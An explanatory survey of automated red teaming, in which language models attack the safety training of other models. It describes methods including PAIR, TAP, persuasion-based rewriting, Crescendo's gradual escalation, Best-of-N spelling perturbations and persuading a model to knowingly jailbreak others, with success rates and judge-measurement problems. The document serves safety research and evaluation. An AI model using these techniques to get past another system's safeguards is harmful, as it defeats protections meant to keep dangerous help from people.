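# Language models as automated attackers on the safety training of other language models

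## How one language model attacks another, and how success is measured

Automated red teaming uses software, often a language model, to find inputs that make another language model break its safety rules. The name comes from security exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. Companies that release chatbots employ people to do this work by hand, but that is slow and expensive, and since 2022 researchers have increasingly used language models for it. The attacking model writes a prompt, receives the reply and tries again, and it can work through hundreds of forbidden requests this way. Developers use such attackers to find weaknesses before a release, but anyone else with a capable enough model can use them too.

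### Safety training and the ways around it

A language model is first trained to predict text, and at that stage it will continue a dangerous request much as it continues a harmless one. Developers then put it through safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests and ignore malicious instructions. In common versions, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the preferred answer more probable. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) describes safety training as raising the odds of safe completions relative to unsafe ones. A model normally produces its answer piece by piece with an element of chance, so a harmful answer can become very unlikely but still be possible, which is why asking again sometimes works.

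A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safety training should make it refuse. Known types range from very long prompts to odd capitalisation, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, but is more often the victim in a prompt injection. There, someone else plants a malicious instruction in material the model will process, such as a web page or an email, and the instruction diverts the model from its task. For example, an assistant asked to summarise an inbox might forward it to a stranger instead. A tester can often check directly whether the emails were sent, whereas someone has to judge whether the text produced by a jailbreak is harmful.

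### Attacker, target and judge

Most of the research uses an attacker model that writes the attacks, a target model that receives them, and a judge, usually another language model or a trained classifier, that scores the target's answers. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target this way. The attacker starts with a description of the job and one harmful request. It writes a prompt, the target answers, and the judge scores the answer for compliance, relevance and quality. The prompt, the answer and the judge's feedback are then added to the attacker's context, and it writes a revised prompt. Models with safety training tend to refuse this work, so the researchers first "unlocked" their attackers by training them further to remove the refusals.

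The judge inside this loop can be different from the one used to calculate the reported success rate. Panfilov and colleagues let the unlocked attacker score its own progress, then used a separate classifier to mark the results. They found that with many attempts per request, the choice of judge inside the loop made no difference to the success rate. Separating the two judges is still a sensible precaution, because an attack that improves by raising a judge's score may find answers that fool the judge instead of answers that help a criminal.

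Everything in this loop happens through messages. Researchers call such an attack black-box because it needs no more access than a paying customer has. A white-box attack uses the target's weights. The best-known example, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a string of characters to the request and repeatedly swaps pieces of it, using the target's internal calculations to find swaps that make a compliant reply more likely. White-box attacks are typically more effective, but they require access to the weights. An attacker can also build an attack on an open model and then send it to a closed one, in the hope that it transfers.

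Success rates also depend on whether the target is a model alone or a whole product. A company can surround a model with safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that screen its inputs and outputs. An attack then has to get past the classifiers as well as the model's own refusals. In Anthropic's automated test, 86% of jailbreak prompts worked on a Claude model alone, and 4.4% worked on the same model behind classifiers. Published figures are often for the model without classifiers.

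### What an attack success rate counts

Anthropic's 86% is the share of 10,000 generated prompts that got through. Most research papers count goals, which are harmful requests in a test set, rather than attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, since it usually gives the share of goals met, not the share of attacks that worked. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) write ASR@1 for the share of goals met by a single attempt, and ASR@N, the best-of-N rate, for the share met by at least one of N attempts.

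Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts at each of ten requests, and 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 2%. The best-of-100 rate, which is the share of requests with at least one success, is 100% if each request had two successes, but 10% if all 20 successes were on the same request.

The usual test set is HarmBench, released in 2024. Its test portion has 400 harmful requests, but few studies use all of them. Feng and colleagues used 159 and Panfilov and colleagues used the first 50, so two results "on HarmBench" may be based on different requests.

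The number of attempts is easier to overlook and can matter more. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which a method based on varying the target's sampling settings reached 89% and GCG reached 31%, and found that the first method had drawn 392 answers per request while GCG had drawn only one. They then took 160 requests from a large benchmarking study and sent each one, unaltered, 50 times to Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, at a setting that makes its answers unusually random. At least one answer counted as a success on 83% of the requests, compared with 88% for the best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study on that model. The judges were not identical, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but an attack that barely beats repeating the request gives little evidence that its added complexity helps.

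### Success as attempts grow

If each attempt on an item succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 2%, the chance of at least one success is about 40% at N = 25 and 87% at N = 100. By this arithmetic, a model that refuses 98 times out of 100 would still comply at least once for most people who ask a hundred times.

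Real attacks depart from the formula for two reasons. First, the attempts in an attacker's loop are not independent, because each prompt builds on the last reply. Later attempts may be better than the first, or the attacker may keep rewording an idea that cannot work. Second, p differs from request to request. If half the requests in a test set have p = 4% and the other half never succeed, the average is still 2%, but the best-of-100 rate is 49% instead of 87%, and more attempts cannot raise it above 50%.

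*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) supplied the standard measurements. Its attack randomly changes the spelling and capitalisation of a request and sends the variants until one works or it reaches a set number of attempts, so it needs no attacker model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's leading models, gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of 159 HarmBench requests when each was sent once, unaltered. The rate rose to 41% with 100 variants per request and 78% with 10,000. With 10,000 variants, all eight models and defended systems in the text experiments gave harmful answers to at least half the requests. Trying 100 variants per request against OpenAI's GPT-4o cost $9 in total and succeeded on about half the requests.

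A single p cannot fit those results. The value that yields 41% at N = 100 would make success on every request nearly certain long before N = 10,000, where Hughes and colleagues measured 78%. Their results were closer to a power law, in which −log(ASR) falls in proportion to N^(−b) for some constant b. From the first 1,000 attempts, they could forecast the text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

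Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the power law in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. Each individual request follows the simple formula, but a test set contains some requests with a tiny p, which take far more attempts to succeed than the easy ones, so the average rises slowly. They proved that, for large N, the average follows a power law only if the distribution of p also follows a power law near zero. Llama 3 8B, another small Meta model, was an exception consistent with this explanation, since every request succeeded within the allowed number of attempts and its curve rose faster than a power law. Hughes and colleagues also found that largely the same requests were hard for most of their models.

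Feng and colleagues turned this into a forecasting method. They assume that p varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts then shrinks roughly as N^(−α), where α reflects how many requests are very hard. With α = 0.3, every tenfold increase in attempts halves the unbroken share. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the best-of-1,000 rate with a mean error of 1.66 points. Applying the simple formula to each request's observed rate gave an error of 12.04 points, largely because this method treats any request with no success in 100 attempts as impossible to break.

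Their results also show that the ranking of attack methods can depend on N, the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, a language model trained to write attacks beat random text changes when each had one attempt. By 15 attempts the random changes were ahead, and at 1,000 their success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for the trained model.

The exact shape of the curve is still in dispute. Biroli fitted a model in which the exponent drifts upward as N grows, so a power law with a fixed exponent would underestimate success at very large budgets. Hughes and colleagues had seen a hint of this, since their forecasts were too low for the models that ended with the highest success rates. Biroli's evidence comes from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the finding would need testing before being applied to the largest commercial systems.

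These curves don't show that an attacker has found a prompt that works reliably. When Hughes and colleagues resent successful text prompts, the prompts worked again only about 30% of the time. A real attacker may also never get 10,000 tries, because a company can watch for users who repeatedly trigger its filters.

### What the judge does to the figure

The crudest automated judge looks for stock refusal phrases and counts every answer without one as a success. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared several automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overstated harm by 0.48 on average, and it ranked the jailbreak methods in roughly the reverse order. The HarmBench classifier and the researchers' own judge were each off by only 0.01. Their judge gives a refusal zero and otherwise averages how specific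 and how convincing the answer is. They also found that jailbreaks that get past safety training tend to make the target less capable, so the answers counted as successes are often vague or incoherent.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored the same attacks with three judges. The targets were three small open models, except in the last row, where the only target was Llama 2 7B. Each figure is the share of test requests on which the attack counted as a success.

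| Attack | Phrase matching | Trained classifier | Language model with StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Unchanged request, 100 answers | 100% | 80% | 50% |

In many of the translation attacks counted as successes, the target had only translated the request back into English. The classifier scored translation much higher than the language-model judge did, and the fictional scenario much lower. Nguyen and colleagues had not validated their language-model judge, though an informal reading by hand gave about 42% for the last row, close to the judge's 50%.

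Judge errors accumulate over repeated attempts by the same formula as successes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it will count about 39.5% of requests as successful attacks after 50 attempts each, even if the target never gave harmful help. Hughes and colleagues guarded against this by reading every flagged answer themselves, but many studies don't.

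*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges, including the HarmBench classifier, with 6,642 human labels and found them on average only slightly better than chance. Much of the difference from Souly and colleagues' results probably comes from the sample. The human labellers in the later study saw only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Best-of-N attacks produce many of the doubtful cases that remained, and the study found that they benefited disproportionately from false alarms. Judge error may therefore explain part of the lead that random text changes held over the trained attacker at 1,000 attempts.

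A judge can distort a comparison between two systems even if it is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both truly fail on half of all requests, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. If the judge tends to miss real failures in the first system and raise false alarms about the second, the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%, and the first system wrongly looks safer.

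Studies also differ in what they count as a harmful answer. Hughes and colleagues accepted any answer with relevant information, even if it was incomplete. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted partial compliance and did not assess whether the instructions would work. In a contest for human testers, Anthropic counted a jailbreak as successful only if it drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Benchmarks can also include requests that are not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten "harmful" political requests in one benchmark and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules in only one case.

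If researchers hold the test set, the number of attempts and the judge fixed, they can use success rates to start to answer the two most important questions about automated attackers. The first is whether more capable models make better attackers, and whether that still holds when the target is more capable too. The second is whether safety training and safeguard classifiers improve fast enough to keep up as attackers improve.

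## The first automated attackers, 2022 to 2024

Work on language models that attack other language models largely starts with a DeepMind project in early 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) set out to find a chatbot's failures before its users did, without paying people to write every test question.

### A chatbot tested by its own model

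The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher had been trained only to predict text, with no safety training in the modern sense, and a prompt placed before each conversation described how the chatbot should behave. The researchers were therefore looking for questions that drew offensive replies, rather than ways to get past refusals. Gopher itself generated the questions, and a smaller version of it, trained on examples of offensive dialogue, judged the replies.

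They tried four ways of generating questions, the later ones building on earlier results. The simplest was zero-shot prompting, in which they asked Gopher to continue a numbered list of questions and collected half a million different ones. In the few-shot method, they put five of those questions into the prompt as examples, favouring ones that had drawn offensive replies. If the judge assigned a reply a probability r of being offensive, the chance of picking the question that drew it was proportional to e^(r/T), with T = 0.1. A question with r = 1 was about 22,000 times as likely to be picked as one with r = 0. The supervised method trained Gopher further on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies.

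The last method was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more frequent. The reward was −log(1 − r), which increases with r, the judge's estimated probability that a reply is offensive. An attacker trained this way can end up repeating one successful question, so the researchers added a penalty for drifting from the starting model and ran the training with three strengths of that penalty.

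| Source of the questions | Share of questions that drew an offensive reply | Share of three-word phrases that were distinct |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 3.7% | 70.5% |
| Few-shot prompting | 7.7% | 66.8% |
| Supervised training | 8.7% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 23.3% |
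| Paid human adversaries | 11.7% | 69.1% |

Even the 3.7% rate amounted to more than 18,000 failures. With the weakest penalty, the attacker collapsed into repetition, and 78% of its questions contained the same word. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) identifies this repetition as the method's main weakness. Later work on reinforcement-learning attackers, such as *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), focused on making them explore more widely.

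The same approach revealed failures that nobody had to specify in detail. The chatbot repeated at least 13 consecutive words of its training data in 1,709 replies to the zero-shot questions. When the attacker asked for contact details, the chatbot gave out real phone numbers, including a hospital's, as its own. Offensive replies became more common as conversations went on, and one offensive reply made another more likely.

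Perez and colleagues also ran a small test of attacker size. A 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher, one-fortieth the size of its target, drew offensive replies to 4.3% of its zero-shot questions, slightly more than the full model's 3.7%. It also did slightly better with few-shot prompting. Its questions were more often offensive themselves, which probably helped. The researchers recognized that outsiders could use the same method against commercial systems, and would need only one attack to work, while the developer has to prevent them all.

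### PAIR: revising a prompt after each failure

By 2023 the leading chatbots had safety training and refused most openly harmful requests, so an attacker had to find another way to present a request that the target would refuse. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which does this without training an attacker model. PAIR gives written instructions to an existing model and runs it in the loop of attacker, target and judge described earlier.

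In PAIR, the attacker assesses its last attempt in writing before producing the next one. The target receives each prompt in a new conversation, so it has no memory of earlier attempts. PAIR normally runs 30 of these loops in parallel, each for at most three rounds, so it sends at most 90 prompts per request. The loops use three sets of instructions, based on role-playing, logical appeal and appeal to authority.

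In the July 2024 revision of the paper, the attacker was Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, and the test set was 100 harmful requests from a benchmark called JailbreakBench. PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests against Vicuna, an open chatbot with little safety training, 73% against Google's Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4. It succeeded on 4% against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 3% against Claude Instant and none against Claude 2. Successful attacks on GPT-4 took 24 prompts on average, while the white-box method GCG used about 256,000 queries per request. An attack on Vicuna took about half a minute and cost less than three cents.

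These rates may be too low. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard, a safeguard classifier from Meta, as the judge because it rarely raised false alarms, but it missed 47% of real jailbreaks when they checked it against human labels.

It is also unclear how much the refinement contributed. In a test with Vicuna as the target, PAIR was most likely to find a jailbreak with the first or second prompt of a loop, and later rounds added less and less. In very long loops the attacker got stuck repeating itself, so the researchers settled on many short loops. These results suggest that much of PAIR's success came from trying many different opening prompts.

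### TAP: searching a tree of prompts

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, kept PAIR's loop but changed how it spends its attempts. In their method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), each round has four steps:

1. The attacker writes four different revisions of every prompt still in play.
2. A second model, the evaluator, discards revisions that no longer ask for the original information.
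3. The remaining prompts go to the target, and the evaluator scores the answers from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search.
4. If there is no jailbreak, the ten highest-scoring prompts survive into the next round.

The search runs for at most ten rounds, with up to 40 prompts in each. PAIR is the special case in which each prompt gets one revision and no prompts are discarded.

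The TAP experiments used the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator. The researchers reran PAIR with the same two models and on the same 50 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests released in 2023. Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests and PAIR on 60%, and TAP used fewer prompts on average (29, compared with 40). Against GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, TAP succeeded on 94% and PAIR on 78%. Both methods did worse against Claude 3 Opus, at 60% for TAP and 24% for PAIR, and TAP needed an average of 116 prompts per request. Llama 2 again resisted almost all attacks, with TAP succeeding on 4% of requests and PAIR on none.

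Against GPT-4 Turbo, the full TAP method succeeded on 84% of requests. When the attacker wrote only one revision per prompt, success fell to 48%, even though the researchers repeated the search 40 times to make up for the lost attempts. When TAP kept the off-topic prompts it normally discards, success fell to 72% and the number of prompts sent more than doubled. Branching therefore accounted for most of the gain. Breadth also mattered more than depth in PAIR, but TAP's extra success came from choosing which branches to continue as well as from having more of them.

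TAP still succeeded on 84% of requests against GPT-4 and 96% against GPT-4o when Llama Guard, a safeguard classifier, screened the answers.

### PAP: forty kinds of persuasion

PAIR and TAP leave the attacker to work out its own approach from a few examples. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) instead collected 40 persuasion techniques from social science research in fields such as psychology and marketing, and had a model rewrite each harmful request using one technique at a time. They called the results persuasive adversarial prompts, or PAP.

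The researchers first needed a model that would rewrite harmful requests to make them persuasive. Models with safety training often refused, so they trained GPT-3.5 further on a small set of examples, using OpenAI's customisation service. Their first attacker learned from 120 rewrites of a single harmful request and could then rewrite requests on other subjects. They used it to produce 33,600 prompts covering 42 requests, and sent them to an ordinary copy of GPT-3.5. That model had blocked all 42 requests in their plain form, but some of the persuasive versions succeeded in each of the 14 categories of harm. Logical appeals and endorsements by authorities were among the most effective techniques, while threats generally did poorly.

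The main experiment used a second attacker, trained on 230 prompts that had worked. It tried the techniques one at a time, each in a new conversation, until GPT-4, acting as judge, gave an answer the maximum harm score. One pass through all 40 techniques counted as a "trial", so the limit of ten trials allowed up to 400 prompts per request. The attacker didn't use the target's replies to improve its next attempt.

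PAP succeeded on at least 92% of the AdvBench requests within ten trials against each of Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. PAIR and TAP had rarely succeeded against Llama 2, so its safety training evidently stopped some kinds of rewording much better than others. PAP failed on every request against Claude Instant and Claude 2 in three trials, or 120 prompts per request. Zeng and colleagues suggested that Anthropic's use of AI feedback in safety training might be responsible, but they could not test this.

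They also reported that GPT-4 was easier to persuade than GPT-3.5 in the early trials. They attributed this to a more capable model understanding a persuasive argument better and so responding to it more. But after three trials the success rates were 88% on GPT-4 and 86% on GPT-3.5, a difference of only one request out of 50, and after ten trials the rate was higher on GPT-3.5 by the same margin. A test of defences gave the idea better support. Rephrasing each prompt before the target saw it cut PAP's ten-trial success rate from 92% to 34% on Llama 2, but only from 92% to 60% on GPT-4. The researchers thought GPT-4 was better at recovering the meaning of an altered prompt, which would also help it understand the harmful request.

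### Crescendo: escalating over a conversation

All three methods attack with a single message. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) described Crescendo, an attack developed at Microsoft that takes place over a conversation. It opens with a harmless question related to the goal, then asks for a little more each time, building on what the target has just written. No single message needs to look harmful, so a filter that checks messages one at a time has little to catch.

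To test why this works, the researchers gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 a three-question conversation that ended in a request for a paragraph containing a swear word. The model was 99.9% likely to comply after both earlier questions, but 17.3% likely without the first. If the last question named the word instead of referring back to the model's own text, the likelihood fell below 1%. Much of the effect came from the target's own earlier replies. Perez and colleagues had similarly found in 2022 that one offensive reply made the next more likely.

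Crescendo began as a manual technique, and the researchers then automated it with GPT-4 as both attacker and judge. Each attack was a conversation of up to ten rounds. If the target refused, the program deleted that exchange from the target's history but kept it in the attacker's, and the attacker could then rephrase, up to ten times. The researchers ran the whole attack ten times per request.

The attack succeeded against GPT-4 in 56.2% of runs on the 50 AdvBench requests, and at least once in ten runs on 98% of the requests. Against Gemini Pro, the figures were 82.6% and 100%. On 12 requests chosen for severity, the attack worked at least once on every target tested, including Claude 3 Opus, whose safety training was much newer than that of the Claude models on which PAP had failed.

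Russinovich and colleagues report that GPT-4's safety training sometimes interfered with its work as attacker and judge. It at times refused to write attacks. When judging, it would sometimes agree that an answer had completed the harmful task but decline to call it a success because the answer broke safety rules. The researchers added a second judge to catch these cases.

### Why weak attackers could beat stronger targets

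The table gives the share of requests on which each method succeeded at least once. These rates are not estimates for current models, because newer generations have replaced all the models these papers targeted: the Gopher chatbot, Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, PaLM 2, Gemini Pro 1.0, Claude Instant, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus.

| Method | Attacker | Limit per request | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B |
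|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Mixtral 8x7B | 90 prompts | 48% | 4% |
| TAP | Vicuna 13B, with GPT-4 as evaluator | 10 rounds of up to 40 prompts | 90% | 4% |
| PAP | GPT-3.5 with further training | 400 prompts | 92% | 92% |
| Crescendo | GPT-4 | 10 conversations of up to 10 rounds | 98% | Not on the same test set |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods because the papers used different versions of GPT-4, different judges and different budgets, and these choices had large effects on the scores. For example, PAIR scored 48%, 54%, 60% and 76% against GPT-4 in the four papers, and the 76% came from ten repeated runs.

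The table shows that an attacker didn't have to be as capable as its target. Mixtral, Vicuna and GPT-3.5 were all less capable than GPT-4, and each jailbroke it on a large share of requests. TAP is the least clear case, because GPT-4 helped Vicuna by scoring the answers and choosing which prompts to keep. Mixtral had no such help in PAIR, where Llama Guard judged only whether each attempt had succeeded, and Mixtral still succeeded on nearly half the requests.

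One likely reason is that the targets differed more in safety training than in general ability. Llama 2 7B was far less capable than GPT-4 but much harder for PAIR and TAP to break. Such differences in safety training could easily have hidden any effect of capability when researchers compared models from different companies. Russinovich and colleagues compared the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, which came from the same developer and generation, and were surprised to find them about equally vulnerable to Crescendo.

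The effect of the attacker's capability was even harder to see, because hardly anyone varied it while keeping everything else fixed. Chao and colleagues did so in one small experiment with Vicuna as the target. As the attacker, Mixtral succeeded on 88% of requests, Vicuna on 78%, and GPT-3.5, the largest of the three, on only 69%. They suggested that safety training made GPT-3.5 a worse attacker, and that GPT-3.5 was also harder to keep to the required format.

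Results from two of the other papers are consistent with this. Mehrotra and colleagues found that PAIR, with Vicuna as the attacker, succeeded on 60% of the AdvBench requests against GPT-4 and 81% against Gemini Pro. Russinovich and colleagues used GPT-4 as the attacker and measured 40% and 33% per run against the same two models, reaching 76% and 80% only after ten runs. The two groups scored PAIR somewhat differently, so the results don't prove that GPT-4 was the worse attacker, but they do suggest that its reluctance may have offset the advantage of its greater capability.

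A strong model that refuses to attack will look like a weak attacker, and these experiments could not separate refusal from inability. According to Panfilov and colleagues, refusals are also why most early studies used models with little safety training, such as Vicuna and Mixtral, which were in practice weaker. Their later comparison of all four methods used attackers that had been unlocked so that they would not refuse.

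## Frontier and reasoning models used as attackers in 2025

The models used as attackers from 2022 to 2024 were mostly weaker than their targets, partly because stronger models refused to attack. In 2025, two research groups used leading models as attackers. One group had to persuade its models to attack. The other used reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and found that most of them attacked when given written instructions. Both groups reported success on more than 90% of requests, but the two figures measure very different things.

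### Talking a model into attacking

In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025), a team at Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests models, jailbroke a model once so that it would jailbreak others. One of the researchers, an experienced red-teamer, talked with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet until it knowingly agreed to help. The researchers wanted its knowing agreement because, if they had tricked it into believing it was writing fiction or doing some other harmless job, they would have had to keep up the deception during the attacks. They added some general advice on jailbreaking and saved the conversation. When a new conversation begins with this text, the model continues as a willing attacker. The same text worked, unedited, on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

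The attacker then works in cycles, each with three stages:

1. The attacker receives a harmful request and one of nine strategies written by the researchers, and plans how to apply the strategy.
2. It holds a conversation of a set length with the target, which sees none of the planning.
3. A judge reports whether the target gave the harmful answer, and the attacker reviews what went wrong.

After a failure, the attacker starts another cycle with access to the full record of its earlier attempts. After ten failed cycles, the program clears that record and moves on to the next strategy, so an attacker can hold up to 90 conversations for one request.

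At first the attacker judged its own success, but it often reported a jailbreak when the target had written only harmless, fictional instructions. The researchers therefore made GPT-4o the judge. They also counted an attack as successful only if a second judge, whose verdicts the attacker never saw, gave the answer its top score.

To choose its attackers, one 2025 study tried five models on 50 HarmBench requests with GPT-4o as the target. Gemini 1.5 Pro and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on nearly all 50. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, succeeded on 20% at most. GPT-4o and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did far worse than the top two. GPT-4o agreed to help but wrote poor attacks, while the June version of Sonnet kept going back to refusing even after it had agreed.

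The main test used the two best attackers and 200 HarmBench requests. The table gives the share of requests on which each attacker succeeded.

| Target | Gemini 1.5 Pro as attacker | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as attacker | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 96.5% | 93.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 93.0% | 91.0% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.0% | 81.5% | 96.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.0% | 14.5% | 29.5% |

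The paper's abstract and Scale AI's web article *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* give the GPT-4o figures the other way round, with 93.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 91.0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The difference is four requests out of 200. Human red-teamers reached 98% against GPT-4o, compared with 39% for PAIR and 42% for PAP, figures that Kritz and colleagues took from earlier studies.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the two best attackers and by far the hardest target, even when it was attacking itself. Kritz and colleagues thought Anthropic's unusual safety training was a plausible reason. If so, the training protected against some attacks much better than others. PAP succeeded on only 2% of requests against this model, whereas Best-of-N had reached 78%. The Scale AI attackers also did worse than the best algorithmic methods against a small model that other researchers had trained specifically to resist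 jailbreaks.

Kritz and colleagues credit much of their attackers' success to learning from failure. Most first cycles failed, and most attackers needed at least six cycles per strategy to be useful. But each extra cycle was also another attempt, so these results don't show how much of the success came from learning and how much from trying more times. Gemini did best with three messages per conversation and Sonnet with six, and in longer conversations both tended to drift away from the goal.

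### Four reasoning models against nine targets

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) used a much simpler procedure in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*. They gave a reasoning model one set of instructions and then let it attack the target without further intervention. The attacker can plan in its reasoning, which the target doesn't receive.

Two of the four attackers, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, are Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The other two, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and xAI's Grok 3 Mini, are closed. The nine targets were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 30B. The attacker's instructions contained a harmful request, suggestions for persuasive strategies, and advice on handling refusals. Each conversation opened with a greeting and ran for ten turns. Each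 of the 36 attacker-target pairs held one conversation on each of 70 requests, producing 25,200 replies from the targets.

Three judges (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3) scored every reply from 0 to 5. A 5 required detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, and only a 5 counted as a success. This standard was stricter than that of the Best-of-N study, which accepted incomplete answers.

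The overall success rate was 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. A request counted as a success if any of the 36 pairs produced a reply with the maximum score of 5 at any point in the conversation, so each request had 360 chances to succeed. This rate can be high even if most pairs usually fail. If every pair had an independent 10% chance on each request, at least one pair would succeed on about 98% of requests. The share of individual replies that scored 5 ranged from 2.31% for requests about drugs to 7.89% for cybercrime. These shares understate the attacks' strength because the attackers deliberately opened with harmless questions.

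The results for each attacker also combine several conversations. In the table, a request counts as a success if at least one of the nine targets gave a reply with the maximum score.

| Attacker | Requests with a success | Average harm score of replies | Refusals in 6,300 replies | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% (63 of 70) | 1.85 | 1,236 | Stopped seeking more after a success |
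| Grok 3 Mini | 87.14% (61 of 70) | 2.19 | 1,014 | Kept asking for more detail |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% (50 of 70) | 1.70 | 801 | Thanked the target and stopped |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.86% (9 of 70) | 0.55 | 2,003 | Revealed its plan or confused its role |

Each target's rate is the share of requests on which at least one of the four attackers got a maximum-harm reply. The rate was 90% for DeepSeek-V3, 71.43% for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B, 61.43% for GPT-4o, 34.29% for o4-mini, 32.86% for Llama 3.1 70B and 2.86%, or two requests, for Claude 4 Sonnet. Claude 4 Sonnet had four conversations about each request, so at most eight of its 280 conversations contained such a reply. It refused in about half of its replies, compared with 4% for DeepSeek-V3. Grok 3 added a disclaimer to 60% of its replies, for instance that the content was fictional or educational.

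The preprint *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) used only 70 requests, so small differences between models mean little. The 95% confidence intervals are 81% to 95% for DeepSeek-R1 and 77% to 93% for Grok 3 Mini, so either could be the better attacker. Among the targets, Claude 4 Sonnet's interval of 0.8% to 9.8% is well below that of the next most resistant model, Llama 3.1 70B, at 23% to 44.5%.

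The judges' scores were fairly reliable on average, but less so at the threshold for success. For the journal version, the three researchers scored 100 randomly chosen replies, and their average scores closely matched the judges' (an intraclass correlation of 0.925, where 1 is perfect agreement). But many replies in a random sample are easy to score, and the success rate depends on whether a very harmful reply gets a 4 or a 5. The judges agreed only moderately on exact scores, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.516, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With 360 replies per request, false alarms could also add up, though averaging three judges should reduce that risk. Grok 3 was both a judge and a target, and the researchers had used it to generate the test requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash was attacker, target and judge.

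To check that the conversations had caused the failures, Hagendorff and colleagues sent each request directly to every target. Direct requests succeeded most often against DeepSeek-V3, three times out of 70, and no target's average harm score exceeded 0.56. Claude 4 Sonnet had the third-highest average, 0.457, even though it was the most resistant in conversation. The targets rarely complied with a plain request, but the control doesn't show how much of the improvement came from persuasion, because each target had one chance per request in the control and 40 in the main experiment. A fairer comparison would have given a simple method such as Best-of-N the same number of attempts.

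### How much reasoning contributed

The journal version added an experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. The researchers gave the attacker's instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which answers without a separate reasoning stage, and had it attack the nine targets on ten randomly chosen requests. They picked this model because its weak safety training made it unlikely to refuse. Only four of the targets' 900 replies received a harm score of 5, and the average score was 0.885, compared with 1.845 for DeepSeek-R1 in the full experiment. The researchers concluded that advanced reasoning was essential for high success rates.

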